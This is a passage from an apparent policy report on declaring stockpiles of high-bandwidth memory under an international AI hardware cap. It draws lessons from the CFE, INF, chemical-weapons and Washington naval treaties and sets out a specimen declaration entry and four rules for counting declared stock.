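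Soviet diplomats explained that the army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks since 1989 and had sent another 8,000 to divisions in Asia or to depots beyond the Urals. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported shortly before the signing that the Soviets had moved tens of thousands of weapons into Asia. According to the history on the Federation of American Scientists site, the Soviet foreign minister had also sent Washington a detailed account in October. The scale of the change still surprised the delegates in Vienna.

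The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, in *The CFE Treaty* (1991), gave several reasons for the withdrawal. The Soviet Union was cutting its forces unilaterally and had agreed with Germany and three eastern European states to remove its troops, but its defence establishment also wanted to avoid destroying equipment under the treaty. US officials had told the committee to expect that the Soviet Union would have to destroy some 100,000 pieces of equipment, but the final requirement was about 23,000. The committee assigned no blame and thought the only practical alternative would have been to negotiate faster.

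The more serious dispute was over equipment that the Soviet Union had reassigned on paper. The Soviet data showed that the high command had transferred three motor rifle divisions to the naval infantry and created new coastal defence forces. Together these units had 933 tanks. The Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based nuclear missiles, had received another 1,701 armoured vehicles. Soviet negotiators argued that naval units were outside the treaty, so their equipment did not count even though it was still west of the Urals. The other 21 signatories rejected this argument. Article III of the treaty counted all equipment of the limited types in the area, with a short list of exceptions that did not include assignment to a navy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, a US commentary on the eventual settlement, puts the uncounted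 equipment at over 6,000 items at signature and almost 5,500 after the Soviet corrections.

The declaration also determined how many inspections the Soviet Union would face, since the quotas depended on the number of military units with listed equipment. The number of these units fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000. The United States then lowered its own forecast for the baseline period from 60–150 inspections to about 45, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the history. A party that declared less therefore received fewer visits. A memory agreement could avoid this by setting a minimum number of inspections regardless of the declared stock.

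American officials also suspected that the Soviet figures were false. They first put the discrepancy at 20,000 to 40,000 items. By January 1991, according to the official history, US intelligence had reduced its estimate to perhaps 2,000 or 3,000. The Washington Times' *Moscow's CFE data proves to be false*, however, reported a remaining gap of 17,000 and a senior CIA official's view that the data were apparently false. According to a Senate text on the Federation of American Scientists site, critics argued that accepting a false baseline would cut the Soviet obligation to about half of what it should be. Satellites could photograph the heavy vehicles in these estimates, but intelligence agencies would find it much harder to estimate a stock of memory in warehouses.

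The United States held up ratification until Moscow agreed to a compromise that let both governments keep their readings of Article III. On 14 June 1991, at a conference in Vienna, the Soviet Union made a legally binding promise to eliminate 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces, as many as its naval infantry and coastal defence forces held. Those forces could keep their own equipment, but only up to the declared numbers, and had to accept challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of a site that another party suspects. The Rocket Forces' vehicles remained outside the treaty's ceilings under a separate limit of 1,701.

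The Soviet government's *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) also closed the loophole for the future by providing that, apart from stated exceptions, all land-based equipment of the kinds limited by the treaty would count "irrespective of assignment" if it was in the treaty's area. A memory agreement could adopt the same principle, so that a stack would count whether it belonged to an internet company, a ministry or an army.

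The equipment beyond the Urals was subject to a weaker commitment, which was political and not legally binding. In its *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), the Soviet government promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces by the end of 1995. Other states were to check this by satellite. The promise covered 14,500 items, but the Senate committee's account implies that more than 50,000 had left Europe. Russia later agreed to honour the promise, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group.

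Holders of HBM would have similar opportunities. Talks on a cap would last months or years, and during that time a company could ship stacks to a foreign subsidiary, sell them in a country outside the agreement, or mount them in a kind of product that the draft exempted. None of this would violate the cap, because it would not yet exist. The stacks could also come back later far more easily than tanks could.

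Setting the data date before the talks became public would limit such moves, because later transfers would not reduce what a party had to declare. But inspectors cannot count what was in a warehouse a year ago, so they would have to rely on records. If the date fell after signature, inspectors could physically check the holdings, but holders would have time to prepare. The INF Treaty used both kinds of date, and a memory agreement could do the same. Each party would declare its holdings on both dates and explain the difference with sales, shipping and production records.

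Whether a party is tempted to declare too much or too little also depends on how the agreement uses the baseline. Under the CFE Treaty, a lower declaration meant less equipment to destroy. Under a fixed memory cap, a party would likewise benefit from declaring too little. If the agreement instead froze each party at its declared level, a company might declare stacks that did not exist and later acquire new ones to match. Inspectors would then have to check for declared stacks that were missing as well as stacks that were never declared.

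### Chemical weapons and nuclear material

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each state must declare the location, total quantity and detailed inventory of its chemical weapons. Inspectors can count shells and bombs, but they have to measure and sample liquid agent stored in containers. They may also seal a container they have checked, so that it does not need a full check at the next visit. This method would suit boxes of loose memory stacks well, provided that the owner did not need the stacks for production.

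The convention also requires states to report transfers and receipts of chemical weapons since 1 January 1946. This history helps other parties judge whether the present inventory is plausible. The equivalent history for HBM would be much shorter, since most of the relevant purchases took place within a few years of the controls.

The International Atomic Energy Agency applies safeguards to nuclear material in peaceful use. INFCIRC/153, its model agreement for states without nuclear weapons, requires an initial report on all nuclear material subject to safeguards. The agency uses the report to set up an inventory for the whole state, covering material of any origin, and its inspectors verify the contents. If HBM declarations also covered stacks of any origin, owners would have less reason to leave out those that reached them in breach of the 2020 restrictions.

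Much nuclear material is in powders, solutions and scrap, and some sticks to pipes and equipment. Measurements of it have errors, so even an honest operator's records rarely match the stock exactly. The IAEA therefore has to judge whether a gap is small enough to have an innocent explanation. It also has to consider whether a state has hidden other material, because an accurate report on the declared material doesn't rule that out.

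### Differences between these objects and memory stacks

Stacks are in one respect easier to account for than chemical agent or plutonium, because they are separate objects and a careful count of a sealed box should give the same answer every time. The uncertainty arises during packaging, where Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of stacks are lost. At that rate, a million of every 5 million stacks would never reach a working accelerator. If the factory discards them without records, nobody can later tell whether they were lost or diverted.

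The number of objects is a greater obstacle. SemiAnalysis's figure of 13 million stacks is about 5,000 times the number of missiles in the INF memorandum. Recording them one by one at the pace of the 1988 inspections would take about 280 years. That figure is too high, because the missile inspectors had to travel between distant bases, but HBM inspectors would still have to count by the box and examine samples.

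Stacks are also very small. By Micron's dimensions, a million unpackaged HBM2E stacks laid side by side would cover 110 square metres, roughly the floor of a large flat. Satellites can help find missile bases and tank depots, but they could not distinguish a warehouse of memory from thousands of other warehouses. Under the INF Treaty, the host had nine hours to bring inspectors to a site, which would be long enough to empty a storeroom of stacks. HBM inspectors would need faster access, or seals and cameras already in place.

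Unlike the missiles and tanks covered by earlier arms-control treaties, which belonged to armed forces, high-bandwidth memory belongs to companies. Before a government could declare its stock, it would have to collect figures from chip designers, packaging firms, cloud companies and brokers, some of whom might have reasons to hide what they hold. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent, because it requires governments to collect and submit declarations from commercial chemical plants that handle certain substances above set quantities. Similar thresholds for memory would exempt small laboratories, but a broker could evade them by dividing a large stock among several firms.

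The INF Treaty's rule confining missiles to listed sites would be harder to apply to high-bandwidth memory. A missile can stay at its base for years, while a memory stack normally passes from its maker through a packaging plant and an accelerator assembler to a data centre. Banning all movement outside listed sites would stop production. Drafters could apply the strict rule to loose stacks, which relatively few firms need to store, and require only periodic reports for stacks already in accelerators.

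## What an HBM declaration would have to cover

The closest model for an HBM declaration is a draft register of AI chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty that would ban large AI training runs. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Article V requires each party to find its clusters of AI chips, move them into monitored facilities and list them.

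### A register built on clusters

Each party has 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to submit its register, and must update it at least every 90 days. The register gives the location, type and quantity of the chips in each cluster, the connections between them, and serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available. Before moving chips, an owner must give the treaty's technical body 14 days' notice and get its approval. Broken, defective and surplus chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell their parts without its express permission.

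The deadline looks optimistic even by the drafters' own timetable. In an appendix, they expect authorities to bring the largest clusters under monitoring on the first day but allow two years to find the smallest.

A cluster falls under Article V if its computing speed exceeds that of 16 Nvidia H100s or its accelerator memory exceeds their combined 1,280 GB. The draft measures speed in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would calculate equally fast. The memory limit is stricter for Huawei's Ascend 910C, because ten 910Cs hold exactly 1,280 GB and an eleventh exceeds the limit. It would take 21 to exceed the limit on speed, based on SemiAnalysis's figures for Huawei's 384-accelerator CloudMatrix system.

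This register does not cover loose stacks. The memory limit applies to sets of AI chips, which the draft defines as circuits that are designed mainly for AI computation or could be effectively repurposed for it. A loose stack does no computation, so it falls outside this definition. A warehouse with 100,000 loose stacks of 16 GB would hold 1,250 times the memory limit, and its owner would not have to list any of them. The stacks might count as "advanced computer chips", a wider class defined by manufacturing process, but Article V does not require an inventory of that class.

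Article VI comes closer, because monitors follow newly produced AI chips from fabrication to installation, including the fabrication of HBM. But a stack made in 2024 is not new production, so monitors would first see it when a packaging firm mounted it beside a processor, and only if they were watching that firm. This is a reasonable design for a treaty about training, because memory cannot train a model until somebody joins it to a processor. Scher and colleagues also regard memory as less important than computing speed. Under a memory cap, however, the count would have to include that stack from the first day.

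Other proposals have a similar gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight of them and divides enforcement into supervising monitored facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. Most existing chips would come under supervision through declarations that states make on joining. The paper covers only AI accelerators, so a loose stack counts as neither a new chip nor an existing one. It also cites figures that suggest how incomplete ownership records can be: researchers had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide to the company that owned them. Loose stacks that passed through distributors and front companies would probably be harder to trace than finished accelerators.

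### The stock by physical state

A register for a memory cap would have to list HBM stacks wherever they are and record a single physical state for each one as of the data date. That state largely determines who has the records and what can go wrong with the count.

A buyer of loose stacks has invoices for them, and the packaging plant has receipts for any it stores on the buyer's behalf. Suppose a chip designer owns 200,000 stacks in a packaging firm's storeroom. The national total would be 200,000 too high if both companies reported them, and 200,000 too low if each assumed the other would. Requiring the company that physically holds the stacks to report them and name their owner would settle most such cases. The sender could remain responsible for stacks in transit at midnight on the data date until the recipient signs for them. Brokers are the hardest holders to cover, because they may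 keep poor records and have no factory whose output would indicate their stock.

A stack in an unsold accelerator is easier to document, because the maker lists finished accelerators by serial number and each model has a known number of stacks. But if the purchasing ledger still shows 80,000 stacks that the factory has already built into 10,000 910Cs, the company will declare them twice. Accelerators with a distributor on approval or back at the factory for repair can be left off both companies' lists. Work in progress needs its own rule, and the simplest is to count a stack as loose until its package passes the final test.

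Once the accelerators are running, data-centre operators keep the records, and their asset lists usually describe whole machines. One CloudMatrix system may be a single line in such a list, but it contains 3,072 stacks with 49,152 GB. If a cloud company rents out the system, the owner, the operator and the customer might each think they should declare it. Small installations could go unregistered. Eight 910Cs hold 1,024 GB, which is below Article V's memory limit, so a company with 1,000 such groups at separate sites could own 64,000 stacks and register none. The draft forbids owners to split clusters to avoid registration, but a company that had always worked from many small sites would break no rule. A memory register should apply any threshold to each owner's total memory.

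The declaration should cover any package that contains HBM, whatever its processor does. Some HBM is packaged with processors that do real non-AI work, and some with processors that only make the package look like a non-AI product. Packages from CoAsia and Faraday, for example, reached China after the controls. According to SemiAnalysis, CoAsia, Samsung's distributor for the region, supplied HBM2E stacks to Faraday, a chip-design firm, which had the packaging company SPIL mount them beside a cheap processor die. SemiAnalysis believed that the packages used weak, low-temperature solder so that Chinese buyers could remove the memory easily. Patel and colleagues later called the chips non-functional. An inventory of AI accelerators would leave out such packages because the processor is not an AI chip.

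A stack removed from its package is a salvaged stack, and its paperwork often ends at removal. It may then be counted twice, in the accelerator's records and in a broker's, or not at all, if the data centre has written the accelerator off as scrap and the broker reports nothing. Each entry for salvaged stacks should therefore give the serial number of the package they came from, if the holder knows it, and the package's own entry should show the memory as missing.

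Holders would be most tempted to misreport defective stacks, because labeling working memory as defective could take it out of the count. A packaging plant that processes a million stacks and reports a 20% loss is claiming 200,000 defective stacks. If it lost only 12%, 80,000 of those are good, enough for 10,000 910Cs. The main evidence is test and scrap records that the plant writes itself. Article V's rule for broken chips would suit stacks well. The holder would list them separately, at their full nominal capacity, until an inspector had certified their destruction. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, which would give owners a reason to hand over scrap that they might otherwise sell to a repair shop. For stacks that a factory threw away before the data date, inspectors could only compare the claimed losses with what is normal for the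 process.

### All stock, or a separate class for old purchases

Parties could declare everything they hold on the data date, whatever its origin, or they could put stock bought before December 2024 in a separate class. That class should only shrink, because China can hardly buy more HBM2E lawfully, so an increase would be evidence of a false entry. The opening figure would also cover a limited set of past sales, which suppliers might be able to confirm. A government might also accept strict rules on new memory more readily if separate rules covered its companies' old stock.

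The class would be hard to define, though. Patel and colleagues estimate that 7 million of the 13 million stacks left Samsung between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement. If they are right, a class that closed on 2 December 2024 would include about 6 million stacks, while one that closed when exporters had to comply would include up to 13 million. Negotiators would also have to decide whether "bought" refers to the order, the payment or the delivery.

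Neither an inspector nor a teardown firm can tell from a stack when its owner acquired it. A readable manufacturing date would rule out stacks made after the cut-off, but not older ones smuggled in later. Grunewald and Akula write that Chinese companies kept acquiring HBM through loopholes in the year after the controls. The HBM2E from the packages that SemiAnalysis described was the same kind of memory as the stockpile.

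An owner could use genuine invoices to pass off later purchases as earlier ones. Suppose a company bought a million stacks in 2024 and has 400,000 left. It then buys 300,000 on the grey market, declares 700,000 stacks of pre-control stock, and says that it has used only 300,000 when it has really used 600,000. The invoices for a million stacks are real, and the warehouse does contain 700,000. To expose the lie, inspectors would have to show that the company had used more stacks than it admitted, for instance by finding up to 37,500 910Cs missing from its records. They might still miss some of the used stacks, because those ruined in packaging never become part of a finished accelerator. If packaging ruined a fifth of the 600,000, the company could claim that those 120,000 were still in storage and present new ones in their place.

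A question about purchase dates would also push some owners towards lying. The lawful route for later purchases leaves records. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* explains that, under the American licence exception for HBM, the packaging site must send the chips' producer a written confirmation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats this as an official export record and can demand a copy. Shipments under the exception also have their own code in American export filings, according to the notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71*. However, HBM2E is too dense for the exception, so an owner who bought loose HBM2E in 2025 will seldom have such papers. Writing "2025" in the date field would come close to confessing that somebody had broken the controls, which the owner could avoid at no risk by writing "2024".

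The broad scope avoids these problems and includes memory that a class for old purchases would leave out. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. At 80 GB each, those accelerators contain 8 to 80 million GB, or roughly 4% to 38% of the estimated 208 million GB in the original HBM stock. Epoch AI expects Chinese production of HBM to grow, and with separate classes, a company that mixed domestic and foreign stacks could move them between classes on paper. The broad scope means more forms for everybody, including American cloud companies with far larger holdings, but a cap on total memory would require those figures anyway.

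It is the better choice for the baseline. If negotiators want to treat the stockpile differently, they could distinguish it by memory generation, which an inspector has some chance of checking, and make declaring the purchase date voluntary.

### What owners have to fear

Even without a date field, a declaration can reveal how the owner got the stock. If Huawei declares several million Samsung stacks, readers will ask who sold them, since Samsung says it stopped supplying Huawei after the restrictions of 2020. Serial numbers could link stacks in a Chinese warehouse to a particular distributor and sale. American courts may have little reach over the Chinese owner, but they may be able to reach its suppliers, its foreign subsidiaries and the banks that handled the payments. SemiAnalysis wrote in April 2025 that TSMC faced a $1 billion fine over wafers worth about $500 million that Huawei had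 obtained through another company, Sophgo. It gave no source for the fine, but a supplier who read of such a sum would be unlikely to encourage customers to declare.

The size of the stock is also a commercial secret. A rival or customer who knew how many loose stacks Huawei had left could work out how many more 910Cs the company could build, and the US government could judge when tighter controls would hurt most. Armed forces also worry that an attacker could use a list of sites to choose targets. Scher and colleagues say that one purpose of concentrating chips in known places is to make them easier to disable if a party breaks the agreement.

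Some owners may be more afraid of their own government. A broker holding smuggled stacks could face customs charges or confiscation at home, and might prefer to sell them quietly before the data date.

### Immunity, secrecy and silence about origin

The most direct remedy is to promise that nobody will face penalties over stacks that the holder declares truthfully and on time. Article V contains no such promise, but Article X protects people who report concealed chips or false declarations, including from civil and criminal action. Having both protections would give owners a safe way to declare and a reason to fear that employees would report them if they stayed silent.

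One objection is that immunity rewards evasion. Companies that obeyed the controls went without memory, while competitors that broke them would keep theirs. Immunity would also encourage more smuggling during the talks, since any stack that arrived before the deadline would become safe to own. An earlier cut-off would reduce that incentive, but owners of stacks bought after it would then have a strong reason to hide them, and the baseline would miss the newest part of the stock.

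A narrower promise would meet part of the objection. Prosecutors could agree not to use a declaration, or anything they learned from it, as evidence, but could still bring cases on evidence they found independently. The US government would give up little that it already had, since many of the holders are companies in China that it could not easily prosecute, while a million hidden stacks could distort the cap for years. It does have real power over suppliers. Holders could be free not to name their suppliers, which would leave existing investigations as they are.

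That promise is only credible if prosecutors do not see the declarations. The draft treaty is a poor model for this. Article X requires the technical body to protect commercial and state secrets, but also to pass everything it receives, including declarations and registers, to the United States and China without filtering. The US government, which enforces the export controls, would receive Chinese companies' lists of stacks, and the Chinese government would receive American companies' lists.

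Confidential annexes could limit the harm from disclosure. Each party would publish or exchange its totals by memory type and physical state, and give site lists and serial numbers only to inspectors who may not pass them on. Scher and colleagues point to START I, which kept its coordinates and site diagrams in a classified agreement. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also prefer self-reporting methods that protect confidential information.

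In one such method, the owner would keep the detailed list and hand over a cryptographic fingerprint of each line, a short code calculated from its text. When inspectors choose a line to check, the owner reveals it and the inspectors recalculate the code. If the owner has changed even one digit since the data date, the codes will differ. Each line would also need to include a long random number, or an outsider could guess serial numbers and test them against the codes. The fingerprints would show that the list had not changed, but not that it was complete.

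The simplest protection is to leave origin out of the declaration. To apply the cap, inspectors need to know that a stack exists, its capacity and where it is. A declared total without suppliers or dates is harder to compare with sales records, but suppliers could report their sales to inspectors separately, in totals by product and year, so that no holder had to name its source. On balance, the declaration should not require origin, because a truthful entry that omits it is more useful than a complete entry that the owner made up.

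### A specimen entry

Each entry would describe one batch of identical stacks, at one site and in one physical state. With 4,800 stacks per batch, a stock of 2.8 million loose stacks would need fewer than 600 entries. The invented example below describes loose HBM2E in a packaging plant.

| Field | Specimen value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number and data date | 0417; 1 March 2028 | Fixes the moment at which the entry must be true |
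| Company in possession | Packaging firm P-12 | Makes one company responsible for reporting the batch |
| Owner | Chip designer D-03, name in confidential annex | Lets inspectors match the owner's books with the plant's and apply thresholds to the owner's total |
| Site and room | Coordinates and storeroom 4, in confidential annex | Tells inspectors where to go, without publishing a target |
| Physical state | Loose | Assigns the stacks to one state only |
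| Memory type | HBM2E, 410 GB/s | Allows a count by generation or bandwidth |
| Capacity of each stack | 16 GB | Separates 8 GB from 16 GB stacks, which look alike |
| Number of stacks | 4,800 | Gives inspectors a figure to check |
| Total capacity | 76,800 GB | Feeds the sum under the cap |
| Boxes and seals | 48 boxes of 100, with seal numbers | Lets inspectors count by the box and skip sealed ones later |
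| Identifiers | Batch and serial numbers where legible, in confidential annex | Exposes a stack that appears in two entries |
| Host or former package | None | Links mounted and salvaged stacks to an accelerator, which prevents double counting |
| Origin and purchase date | Blank (voluntary) | Helps later comparison with sales records, without forcing a confession |
| Responsible official | Name and signature | Makes a person answerable for a false entry |

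Inspectors would use the box and seal numbers to check the declaration during the visit that follows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual order of verification for AI chips as a self-report, then a physical inspection, then continued monitoring so that the chips do not disappear.

The identifier field will be the hardest to fill in. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chip registry in which producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer, and suggests that manufacturers could add a unique identifier to each chip during production. The registry could begin with reports from six companies, none of which makes HBM. Stockpiled stacks left the factory years ago, so a holder can only copy the manufacturer's marks, and may be unable to read them once the stack is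 inside an accelerator. For mounted stacks, the declaration would have to give the accelerator's serial number instead. A CloudMatrix system would need one entry listing 384 serial numbers, with eight stacks for each and a total of 49,152 GB.

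## How declared stock would count against the cap

The agreement needs a rule for adding up the stacks that the parties declare. Depending on the rule, the same holdings could exceed the cap or use less than half of it. The rule also affects whether an owner gains by declaring too much or too little.

### The stock measured in H100s

Negotiators would probably want to express the stock in a familiar unit, such as the memory of Nvidia's H100 accelerator. SemiAnalysis's 13 million stacks would hold 208 million GB if all of them were the 16 GB version, like those in Huawei's 910C. At 80 GB for each H100, that gives:

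208 million GB ÷ 80 GB = 2.6 million H100s, compared by memory capacity

Comparing by bandwidth gives a much lower figure. Micron rates HBM2E at up to about 410 GB/s per stack, while Nvidia lists about 3,350 GB/s for the SXM version of the H100, the version that Scher and colleagues use as their unit.

13 million × 410 GB/s ÷ 3,350 GB/s = 1.6 million H100s, compared by memory bandwidth

The result is lower because the H100 uses newer memory, with about 1.6 times as much bandwidth per gigabyte. Patel and colleagues calculate that 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Those chips would match about 1.6 million H100s in memory bandwidth, since one 910C has almost exactly as much as one H100. In computing speed, they would match only about 1.3 million H100s, according to SemiAnalysis's figures.

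These figures are high-end illustrations, because packaging plants have already used much of the stock and ruined part of it, and some accelerators may have failed or left China. Some stacks may hold less than 16 GB. If a quarter of them held 8 GB, the total would be 182 million GB, or the memory capacity of 2.3 million H100s. The bandwidth figure would stay the same.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes basing a pause in AI training on computation. It keeps memory measurements for secondary checks because they are complex and variable. That objection applies to memory operations per second, which depend partly on the program that is running. The example below uses a stack's rated capacity, which is fixed and therefore a simpler unit for an inventory. China might reasonably ask for bandwidth instead, because its older stacks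 would then use up less of the cap.

### Four counting rules

Let A be a party's pre-control memory in loose stacks and B its pre-control memory in accelerators. C is its other memory in loose stacks, D is its other memory in accelerators, and K is the cap. For the timed reduction, E is the party's excess over the cap when the transition begins, T is the length of the transition, and t is the time since it began.

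In this example, an invented party has 13 million intact pre-control stacks of 16 GB each. Three million are loose, so A is 48 million GB, and ten million are in accelerators, so B is 160 million GB. The party also has 12 million GB of other loose memory and 100 million GB in other accelerators, for a total of 320 million GB. The cap is 280 million GB, and the transition lasts four years.

| Rule | Formula | Memory counted | Result |
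|---|---|---|---|
| Full count | A + B + C + D ≤ K | 320 million GB | 40 million GB over the cap |
| Exemption for pre-control stock | C + D ≤ K | 112 million GB | Room for 168 million GB more |
| Mounted stacks only | B + D ≤ K | 260 million GB | Room for 20 million GB more |
| Full count with timed reduction | A + B + C + D ≤ K + E × (1 − t/T) | 320 million GB | Within the limit at first; must shed 10 million GB a year |

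Under a **full count**, the party would have to destroy or export the equivalent of 2.5 million of its stacks. The United States could argue that a stockpiled stack works as well as any other of its type, and that a cap would not limit much with 208 million GB outside it. China could answer that its companies built up the stock because the United States was about to cut off their supply, and that slow HBM2E would use up the cap as quickly as better memory.

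The level of the cap matters at least as much as the counting rule. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that the United States controlled more than 70% of the world's deployed computing power, so American companies presumably hold far more HBM than Chinese ones. An equal cap on both countries would therefore require larger cuts from the United States, while caps proportional to existing holdings would preserve its lead.

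Exempting pre-control stock would let the party in the example add 168 million GB and hold 488 million GB in all, 74% more than the cap. China could say that the purchases were mostly lawful when its companies made them, and that the exempt stock would shrink as it wore out. The American objection is that an exemption would reward the rush to buy and encourage every government to stockpile before the next agreement.

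Who gains depends on how the drafters define the exemption. If it covered only foreign HBM in China, China would gain. If it covered all HBM that any party acquired before the December 2024 controls, American cloud companies could exempt the many accelerators they already had. They might then gain more than China, which would have good reason to oppose an exemption that seems to favour it.

The cap could count only mounted stacks. One reason to leave out loose stacks is that a stack can't be used for AI until it is mounted. The rule would help Chinese chip designers with stacks in storage. It would also help Nvidia and its suppliers, who need loose stacks to keep their packaging lines running and would not want that stock to count against an American allowance.

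The rule is risky because it sets no limit on loose memory. The party in the example has 60 million GB of it, enough for nearly 470,000 910Cs, and could lawfully buy more. If it left the agreement, it would need only processors and packaging capacity to turn those stacks into accelerators. Patel and colleagues expected the foundry SMIC to make processor dies for about a million 910Cs in 2025, and some of those dies to go unused for lack of HBM. If such dies are still in storage, their owner needs loose memory to use them. A separate ceiling on loose stacks would reduce the risk, but the stacks would then count toward a limit after all.

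Under a full count with timed reduction, the limit for the party in the example would fall from 320 million GB to 310 million after one year and to 280 million after four. China would gain time to wear out hardware it had already paid for, and the United States would get a complete count. If American holdings exceeded the American cap, American companies would have the same time to adjust. The drawback for the other side is that the excess would remain usable during the four-year transition, which is a long time in AI.

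This is the most workable of the four rules because it delays the burden on the holder but still counts all the memory eventually. It also has a precedent in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

### The Washington treaty's timed reduction

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers. *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924) lists every capital ship that each power could keep, with its tonnage. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their other capital ships, including unfinished ones.

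Some powers began above their eventual ceilings. Britain kept 580,450 tons of capital ships although its ceiling was 525,000, and France started 24% above its own. Tables in the treaty set out which old ships each power would scrap and when it could build new ones, year by year until 1942. By the end of the schedule, Britain and the United States would each have had 15 ships of 35,000 tons, for a total equal to their 525,000-ton ceiling.

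The treaty ended before the schedule was complete. Any party could end it at the close of 1936 by giving two years' notice, and Japan did so. A memory agreement should therefore require most of the reduction early and finish it well before any party can lawfully leave. Otherwise a party could use its excess memory for most of the transition and withdraw before the final cuts.

The ceilings were also unequal, with Japan's at 60% of the British and American figure. When France ratified the treaty, it declared that the ratios did not express the relative importance of the powers' maritime interests. China or another party with a low memory cap could similarly accept its cap while declaring that the cap does not reflect its relative importance.

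### Incentives to misstate

If the agreement sets each cap as a share of declared holdings, owners gain by declaring too much. Suppose every party must cut to 80% of what it declares. The party in the example holds 320 million GB, so it should cut to 256 million. If it declares 400 million GB, its cap becomes 320 million and it need not cut anything. It would have to declare 5 million stacks that don't exist, and inspectors might notice that they were missing. But it could make up part of the number with dead stacks from packaging plants, which look like working ones in a box and would become valuable as soon as negotiators agreed on a percentage.

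The British government did something similar before the Washington conference. According to Navy General Board, a naval history website, historians agree that Britain formally ordered four very large capital ships a few weeks beforehand purely as bargaining chips. The Treasury did not intend to pay for them. The negotiators then counted the four ships toward the tonnage Britain was giving up. The treaty lists them as "building or projected" among the British ships to be scrapped, and the Japanese list includes eight ships that Japan had not yet begun.

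A fixed cap has the opposite effect. If the party in the example declares 280 million GB and hides the rest, it avoids destroying 2.5 million stacks. Let G be the value to an owner of keeping hidden memory, p the chance that inspectors find it, and F the penalty if they do, on top of losing the stacks. On average, hiding pays if:

(1 − p) × G > p × F

With a 10% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed nine times the value of the hidden memory to deter the owner. A government would also weigh its reputation and the risk of the agreement collapsing, which the formula can include only as part of the penalty, F. Paying owners for surrendered stacks would make hiding memory less attractive, because an honest owner would lose less.

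Announcing the data date in advance can encourage buying, as the rush to buy Samsung's stacks in December 2024 suggests. Patel and colleagues describe the same pattern with chipmaking equipment. Japan and the Netherlands often took six months to match new American controls, or never did, and Chinese companies used the gap to order years' worth of tools. The memory maker CXMT stockpiled tools in 2024 because it expected Washington to put it on a trade blacklist, but Washington did not.

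These cases are imperfect evidence for a memory agreement, because the buyers feared losing their supply altogether, while a data date would only change how memory counts. Under a full count with a fixed cap, a late purchase gives the buyer no lasting advantage, since it may have to destroy the memory later. Late purchases help the buyer if the cap is a share of holdings or if stock held on the data date is exempt. They also help under the timed reduction, because a larger excess at the start gives the party a larger temporary allowance.

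One late addition can also raise the limit for everybody. At the Washington naval conference, the United States first proposed scrapping the Japanese battleship Mutsu as unfinished, although Japan had commissioned her 19 days before the conference opened. Japan insisted on keeping her. The British minister Austen Chamberlain explained the consequences to Parliament in May 1922 (Hansard, 1922). Mutsu would have given Japan two ships of the latest design, so the United States insisted on completing two more of its own, and Britain then had to build two to preserve the agreed ratios. The treaty therefore permitted five more modern battleships than the American proposal. In exchange, Britain and the United States agreed to scrap six older ships.

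Negotiators of a memory cap could face the same sequence. At 16 GB each, the 7 million stacks from the final rush would hold 112 million GB. If China won an exemption for them and the United States demanded and received an equal allowance, the agreement would permit 224 million GB more than its drafters intended.

### An earlier data date and a freeze on transfers

A retrospective cut-off date removes the incentive to buy more memory just before an agreement is signed. The Washington Naval Treaty was signed in February 1922, but two of its rules used 12 November 1921, the day the conference opened. Aircraft carriers that existed or were under construction on that day counted as experimental, and their owners could replace them at any age. The general ban on starting new capital ships also ran for ten years from that day.

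A memory agreement could use an earlier date in a similarly limited way. The parties would count everything they held on the current data date but calculate any exemption or temporary allowance from their holdings on the earlier one. If the party in the example had held only 300 million GB on the earlier date, its temporary allowance would start at 20 million GB instead of 40 million, and it would have to shed the other 20 million at once. Companies that bought memory lawfully between the two dates would complain, with some justification. Some would also backdate their purchases, so the allowance should be small enough that they would gain little from a false invoice.

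A freeze on transfers would cover the period before the first inspections. From the day the talks became public, companies could not buy, sell, import or export loose stacks, except to supply packaging plants on an agreed list. The draft by Scher and colleagues has milder rules that could apply afterwards. Inspectors may observe each transfer of AI chips, and for international transfers the sender and recipient must agree on the route and custody with the treaty's technical body. Emergency transfers can go ahead, with notice as soon as practicable.

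A packaging plant could probably work from its own stock during a freeze of a few weeks, but a year-long freeze would do more damage than the evasion it prevented. A freeze also relies on governments to police their own companies before there are any foreign inspectors. At best it would stop large, well-documented sales, such as Samsung's in December 2024, while small sales by a broker moving memory in a van would be much harder to stop.

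### Proof of destruction

A party above its cap needs an agreed way to get rid of memory. The Washington treaty required that a scrapped ship could never fight again, and it allowed three methods. The owner could sink the ship, break it up by destroying or removing all machinery, boilers, armour and plating, or convert it into a gunnery target. Each owner could keep only one capital ship at a time as a target.

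The owner had to remove or destroy the ship's guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and other equipment needed for combat within six months of the treaty taking effect, and finish scrapping the ship within 18 months. Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* shows that both periods started late, because the five powers did not deposit their ratifications until August 1923. Scrapping could therefore lawfully finish as late as February 1925, three years after the treaty was signed.

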